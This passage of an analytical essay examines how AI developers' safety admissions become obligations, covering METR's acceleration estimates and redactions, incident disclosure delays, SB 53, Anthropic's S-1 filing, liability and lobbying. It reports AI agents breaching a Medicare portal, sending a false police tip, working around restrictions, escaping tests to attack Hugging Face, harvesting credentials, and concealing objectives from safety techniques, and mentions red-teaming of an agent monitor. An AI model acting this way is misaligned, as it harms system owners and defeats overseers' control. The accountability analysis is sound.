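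This was also a constraint, and a more convincing one, because OpenAI would have had a product to sell in October if it had ignored its own tests. However, OpenAI set both the tests and the standard for passing them. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI may have lost only about a month of sales from a better model. A deceptive model might also have driven customers away, in which case commercial caution alone would have led to the same decision.

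### What six weeks are worth

Anthropic's six-week delay was the longest of the three. It affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei announced it on 30 November in the sequel to his September essay, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

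The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different figure. Its forecasters modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 10 hours for each week of delay.

A six-week delay can shrink this much because it holds up only one part of one company's work. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, the company may make up some of the lost time later, and its competitors have not stopped. The following calculation uses invented fractions, not the project's own, to show how these effects combine. Suppose 40% of Anthropic's progress depends on the delayed training, 40% of that loss is permanent, and 40% of the remaining loss carries over to the frontier as a whole:

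42 days × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 days

Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, because they were measuring different things. A six-week delay may be a serious sacrifice for Anthropic even if it hardly postpones the danger. The delay's value as a costly signal, in Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's sense, depends on the size of the sacrifice, but people at risk from AI care more about how much the delay postpones the danger.

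The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose. Better security could prevent the theft of a dangerous model, which would be valuable even if the model arrived only two days later than planned. Judging the delay's value would require knowing what Anthropic improved in those six weeks and whether it would have restarted on schedule if the improvements had failed. Amodei set a minimum length for the delay but did not publish a test that the company must pass to end it.

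At the same time, he announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Together these steps are a bigger sacrifice than the training delay alone, and they make the announcement harder to dismiss as a gesture.

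Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project but thought it did not go far enough. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. If the group is right about the time needed, a six-week delay would be far too short, even if it postponed danger by the full six weeks.

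Others had doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the company's proposal for a global way to slow or pause AI was genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic's delay counts against the strongest version of that claim, but nobody will know until January at the earliest whether the company met its own new standard or simply waited six weeks.

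### A threshold near two

Anthropic has a threshold for the danger that worries Amodei most, AI that speeds up the development of better AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 defines it. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI's help must also be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other resources.

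In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. The company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

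This gap came to light because Anthropic had shown the private version to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been literally true, as Royal Caribbean's boast about its wastewater treatment was, but still too reassuring.

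In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about whether those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which METR found plausible.

METR's review came out on 5 November, 83 days after the risk report. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress before the public learned of the correction as it would once have made in about 24 weeks. Companies also use new models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that one unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

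### What METR could see and what it could publish

The review was one of two reports that METR published that day. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

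Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, internal forecasts and employee surveys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR had not asked to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa.

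METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its main benchmark analysis used a composite of many tests and gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

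METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. This estimate was also uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. In informal polls, staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated those answers as very loose evidence. Faster work may also not speed up overall progress by the same amount, since someone who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait weeks for the results.

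With estimates this uncertain, a threshold of 2 makes a poor stop rule unless someone decides in advance how certain the company must be that it has been crossed. A cautious rule might take effect at a one-in-four chance that the rate had doubled, while a lenient one would let the company continue until it was nearly sure. Anthropic's definition leaves room for caution because it covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it observes, but the company itself judges what to expect.

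Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and he called the redacted details commercially sensitive.

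The safety reason is serious. If AI development is dangerous because it is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would increase the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR thought that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A regulator that could read the full evidence in confidence would ease the problem without helping competitors. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, suggested that Congress obtain the complete version.

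METR provides only part of what independent verification requires. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR also controlled its own methods and conclusions. But Anthropic had invited METR and could withhold evidence from the public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, a protection that readers of Vale's dam certificates did not have.

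METR's record suggests that an invited evaluator can still be critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of staff. The later assessment had much better data, although nobody has shown that METR's criticism was the reason. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October.

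In the week of METR's reports that autumn, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR may have influenced even the first filing, because Anthropic had to read the findings before it could redact them. But Anthropic's lawyers might have insisted on the same words without METR.

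The assessment constrained what Anthropic could credibly say about its progress, but it is unclear whether it constrained the work itself. Amodei announced the training delay twenty days after the amended filing. He presented the delay as voluntary and did not say that the threshold required it.

Chan and Huamani contrast the doubled pace with Amodei's call to slow down. The contrast describes the company fairly, but it does not show that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because METR measured a whole year of progress and Amodei published his first essay only 47 days before the assessment ended. Repeating the measurement in 2027 would be a fair test.

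### How long the people affected waited

An evaluator can take eleven weeks to assess a trend, but the owner of a computer system needs to know much sooner if an AI agent has entered it. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long it can take owners to find out.

In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

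In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police system marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The complaint combines two faults that need different remedies. A company that has not noticed what its AI system did needs better monitoring, and a reporting deadline will not help until it has that. A company that has noticed and says nothing is hiding a failure, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model. If investigators published when each company first knew, outsiders could tell the two faults apart.

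People can do less with a disclosure when it comes late. After two months, a system's owner may no longer have the records that would show what an intruder did, and the system has been exposed to the same weakness throughout. Under the fracking laws, too, rivers improved more where companies had to file their forms sooner. The companies largely decided when to disclose these two incidents, and the victims could not ask about them because they had not noticed them.

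Both developers eventually published unflattering details. By 16 October OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

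Anthropic made another awkward admission in its August risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for misuse, and then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders would have struggled to find that gap, so the disclosure does not fit the theory that companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing their own failures.

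Anthropic's suspension of internet access constrains what it can test, but the company chose this limit and can end it. The Australian government responded to the Medicare breach by planning stricter rules for AI. That could lead to accountability, but the outcome remains undecided until the rules bind someone. The late notice gave the police and the prime minister a second reason to be angry and provided no reputational cover.

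### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

Companies decide most of what outsiders learn about incidents, but their employees can sometimes tell an evaluator more. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides.

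OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it dismissed had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

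Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee can break a real confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. AI companies also have good reasons to protect information, since METR itself had reported two security incidents earlier that year, though it believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive. But a company could enforce an ordinary rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrassed it. It would help to know what the researchers shared, what OpenAI had already agreed to show METR, and how the company had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety.

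METR's study of OpenAI's monitoring came out less than two weeks after the dismissals, so some critical findings still reached the public. But the study may have been finished before the dispute began, and OpenAI had agreed to it. Evaluators also need employees who will tell them which questions to ask, especially when the company decides what data the evaluators see.

It is unclear what the dismissals show about OpenAI's motives. Even if the company was within its rights, they could weaken outside scrutiny, because other employees do not know exactly what the three did wrong. A researcher who is unsure whether a conversation with METR is allowed can stay safe by avoiding it. OpenAI could make this less likely by publishing a clear list of what staff may tell an approved evaluator without asking first.

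## How law turns an admission into an obligation

California's SB 53 gives some protection to people in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Since January 2026 it has barred AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on it. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53 also gives legal force to some of what companies publish about themselves. Securities law, liability and consumer protection law, and the federal government's executive powers can also turn a company's statements into obligations. As of December 2026, executive power was the only one of these that officials had used to take a model off the market.

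### Binding a company to its own framework

SB 53 made California the first state with broad safety and transparency rules for advanced AI, according to the National Law Review. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company that reached the same abilities with less computing would not be covered. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

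California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the violations, which include a company's failure to comply with its own framework. This is the most direct way American law turns a developer's promise into a duty, but California does not set how strict the promise must be. Many frameworks promise so little about pausing that a company could hardly break them. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

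SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An executive's essay that understates the risk could therefore violate the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after heavy lobbying, resembles SB 53. The EU's AI Act goes further for models with "systemic risk". It presumes this status for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

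| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Highest fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | An office within New York's financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
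| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The fines differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. In the invented example of the careful and careless companies, being believed was worth $100 million, so a $1 million fine would not stop either company from making empty admissions even if the state were certain to impose it.

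By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have imposed a penalty under these laws. New York could not yet do so, the European Commission had been able to fine AI developers for only four months, and California had been able to impose penalties for eleven months.

### What can still go unreported

California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most of the kinds of incident listed in Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) require death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside testing and significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July, and they are not known to have hurt anyone. On a plain reading, OpenAI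 may have had no duty under the law to report the incident that horrified the Engagious focus groups.

The public will learn little even about the incidents companies report. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual figures, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The fracking forms, by contrast, named each well and its operator. Private citizens also cannot sue over a violation (National Law Review).

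The largest gap may concern models that companies use internally. Every three months, large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU code asks for a description of how a model is used, including its part in developing and evaluating other models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that neither specifies which facts a developer has to give or make public. They suggest questions such as these:

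- Do models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether its models can consistently fool the systems that monitor them?
- How much of the company's computing goes to running internal models?

A developer could send California a truthful quarterly summary that answered none of these questions. Charnock and colleagues accept that some answers would help competitors or push them to automate their own research faster, so they propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. They also concede that regulators might find the answers alarming, which gives companies a reason to answer vaguely and regulators a reason to insist on answers.

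### Why a prospectus carries more risk than an essay

A company that sells shares to the American public has to tell investors about the main risks. False or incomplete statements in its filings can lead to SEC action, private lawsuits or criminal charges (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025). The rules are stricter for a first sale of shares, when investors can sue over a materially misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue over a misleading essay, but usually have to show that the writer knew it was misleading or was reckless.

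This threat does not guarantee useful disclosure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that listed AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. The researchers read statements from 50 companies closely and found that many were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

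In *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (February 2026), the securities lawyer Meredith Ervine wondered whether AI developers would warn investors about human extinction. She searched existing filings and found that they described harm to society mainly as a threat to a company's reputation.

Anthropic published its registration statement, known as an S-1, on 26 October. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk factors ran to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

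Several of the admissions are specific. Anthropic says that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic also warns that Claude does a growing share of its safety research and could undermine that research if misaligned (Nolan, 2026).

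The filing also reports that four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, one more than Anthropic had announced in the summer. In one case Mills describes, a model gained administrator access with a password it had found, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

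The filing is more reserved about extinction. Anthropic tells investors that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company about existential risks. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions the subject only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Amodei, by contrast, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

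### The shield in the small print

Risk factors protect companies as well as investors. Ervine writes that part of their purpose is "to protect the company against lawsuits". An investor who loses money after an accident at Anthropic will have trouble claiming surprise, because the company had warned at length about many kinds of accident.

The protection has limits, which the law firm Katten sets out in *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability*. In April 2026 a New York judge dismissed a suit against the database company MongoDB because it had warned specifically that customers might use its main product less. But courts have let suits proceed in other circumstances:

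- **The risk had already happened.** The exercise company Peloton warned that it might end up with too much stock when, investors alleged, it already had too much and was selling at a discount.
- **The company left out how serious the risk was.** Hesai, which makes sensors for vehicles, disclosed that one product line had lower margins than another, but not how much lower.
- **The warning was boilerplate.** A sentence that would fit any company tells investors nothing about this one.

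Katten also notes that a statutory protection for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings, though an older judge-made doctrine can still apply.

The Peloton ruling gives a company good reason to change "may happen" to "has happened" once a risk materialises. That could be why Anthropic reported the break-ins as facts and amended its filing in November to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though only Anthropic and its lawyers know. If so, securities law led to a plainer public statement than the one in the August risk report.

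Companies owe the duty to warn to investors, who can decline to buy. The Fortune commentary *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticises the filing for saying little about the risks to everyone else. Few investors seem to have minded the warnings. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, and its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). This doesn't show that investors thought the danger was small, because refusing the shares would not have protected them from a catastrophe. Ervine also asks who could sue after an extinction.

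### When a warning makes harm foreseeable

People harmed by a company's AI may be able to sue it for negligence, even if they own no shares. They must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A company is generally not liable for harm that nobody could have foreseen, so its own earlier warnings can be valuable evidence against it.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947 that shows why. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

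B < P × L

Suppose better containment for a risky test would cost $3 million, and an escape would cost other people $50 million. If the company could reasonably estimate the chance of escape at 2%, the expected loss is $1 million and it may go ahead without the containment. If its own evaluations indicate a 10% chance, the expected loss is $5 million and going ahead is negligent. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but a published finding of higher risk can make it negligent to skip a precaution in the same way.

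A company also cannot excuse itself by pointing to equally careless competitors. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, although most tugboats had none. They argue that courts could similarly treat voluntary AI safety standards as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

In such a case, a test showing that a model escapes from its environment is much more useful than a general warning like Altman's to the Security Council, because only the test makes a break-in at a particular company foreseeable.

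California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on knowledge of this kind when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing while assuring the public of strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

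The caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Public nuisance covers harm to a whole community, and American governments have used it against polluters and opioid makers. Under these laws, Bonta can seek court orders as well as fines, which may matter more to OpenAI than SB 53's $1 million. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

The case also suggests that an official with legal powers can learn more than a company publishes. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control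 of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is large. Bonta still accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

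Four days before Bonta sued, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups are asking for far more than Bonta is, and they have to persuade a court to act on harm that mostly hasn't happened yet.

Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. Anthropic concedes in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in 1957 and capped operators' liability at the insurance available. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap limits what victims can recover but does not reduce the damage.

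### What the Federal Trade Commission asked for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

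Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models. At that stage the FTC was collecting evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law.

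Companies are more likely to be liable for deception when they reassure customers than when they warn them. A customer can complain of being misled by a claim that a company supervises its models constantly, but has a weaker case if the company warned before the sale that the product might end the world. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order that lasts for years and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

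### Nineteen days without two models

The federal government acted much faster in June 2026. President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that they amount to licensing in practice.

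Anthropic did not choose the withdrawal. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the export controls. The episode can count as accountability only if officials acted on the company's own warnings, which remains an open question.

The public evidence on this is inconclusive. Officials had warnings to draw on, because Anthropic had announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a broad release. But the administration was already hostile to the company. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When the June controls came, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasted that his department had already thrown Anthropic out "forever".

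Courts have disagreed about the government's motives in that earlier dispute. Nolan reports that a district court found in August that the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation, but that a divided appeals court panel upheld the label in September. Neither ruling concerned the export controls. A Commerce Department document that cited Anthropic's system card would be good evidence that the company's candour led to the withdrawal. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

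Whatever the motive, the government showed that it could halt the sale of a frontier model almost at once. It did so without a published limit like the one for British fracking, so neither Anthropic nor the public could tell which finding would halt sales or what would allow them to resume. Officials with this much discretion can protect people from a dangerous model, but they can also punish a company they dislike.

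### When candour is punished

Every legal route described here can also lead companies to disclose less, because publishing a frank evaluation gives regulators a reason to intervene and plaintiffs evidence that harm was foreseeable. Lyon and Maxwell's well-regarded company similarly publishes nothing when activists punish half-truths.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company discovers an incident nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost $40 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Hiding it would cost nothing unless someone found out, in which case the company would lose $200 million. A company that cared only about money would report the incident if the chance of discovery were above 20%. Lawmakers could lower that threshold to 5% by cutting the cost of a prompt report to $10 million or raising the loss from discovered concealment to $800 million.

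American law already protects some kinds of honesty. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the fault in place. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The programme excludes accidents and crimes, so it encourages people to report near misses without excusing the worst conduct.

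A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties for incidents that a developer reported promptly and increase them for those it hid. Its effect would still depend on the chance of discovery. OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack secret from Hugging Face, but if a model misbehaves only on its developer's computers, the chance of discovery may be close to zero unless an inspector can examine them or an employee can safely report the incident.

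## Lobbying and the evidence of regulatory capture

AI developers also try to influence how strictly governments regulate them. While Altman and Amodei publicly asked for regulation, their companies, colleagues and investors commented on draft bills, hired lobbyists and funded political campaigns. Critics call this regulatory capture, but they use the term for two opposite complaints.

Regulatory capture can take two forms. In the first, companies obtain weak rules by getting a safeguard removed, delayed or made voluntary, as the oil industry did with the American offshore regulator. They ask for exemptions, lower fines and later deadlines. In the second, described in Stigler's theory, large companies obtain strict rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. They ask for licences and other fixed costs, and for thresholds low enough to catch small competitors. A company can also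 want both, for example by supporting a licence but resisting any audit of the companies that hold one.

### What policy experts described in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. The definition therefore excludes lobbying that fails or improves a law, as well as bad laws that companies did not influence.

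Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at similar organisations in Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

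| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some risks and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research or supplying the computing power for it |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
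| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only four interviewees considered donations important at the time.

Agenda-setting is the channel of regulatory capture most closely related to public warnings. One interviewee thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another suspected that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law because this requires little of them and forces competitors to catch up. SB 53 later did something similar by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the leading companies already had.

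Most interviewees worried about weak regulation or none, and most did not believe that American AI policy was already captured. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet built successful businesses to protect, but that reason no longer holds given Anthropic's revenue. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about companies that train frontier models, but not about small firms that adapt a model someone else has published.

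Interviews are useful because much lobbying leaves no public record. But they show only what experts believe about influence, and an expert may know that a company met a senator without knowing whether the meeting changed the bill. The list of channels may also have prompted some answers. Leaving out company employees removed one source of bias, but it also excluded the people who knew best what the companies had requested.

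### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines capture more broadly, as an industry influencing, manipulating or undermining the authorities that oversee it, or steering rules towards its own benefit at the public's expense. Under the first part of this definition, influence can count as capture even if no harmful policy follows.

The researchers sorted the industry's methods into 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection they had assembled on the subject and 75 from Reuters coverage of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025.

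The researchers counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms and found none in 11 of the articles. The most common mechanisms were those for shaping public debate and evading the law. Nearly half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

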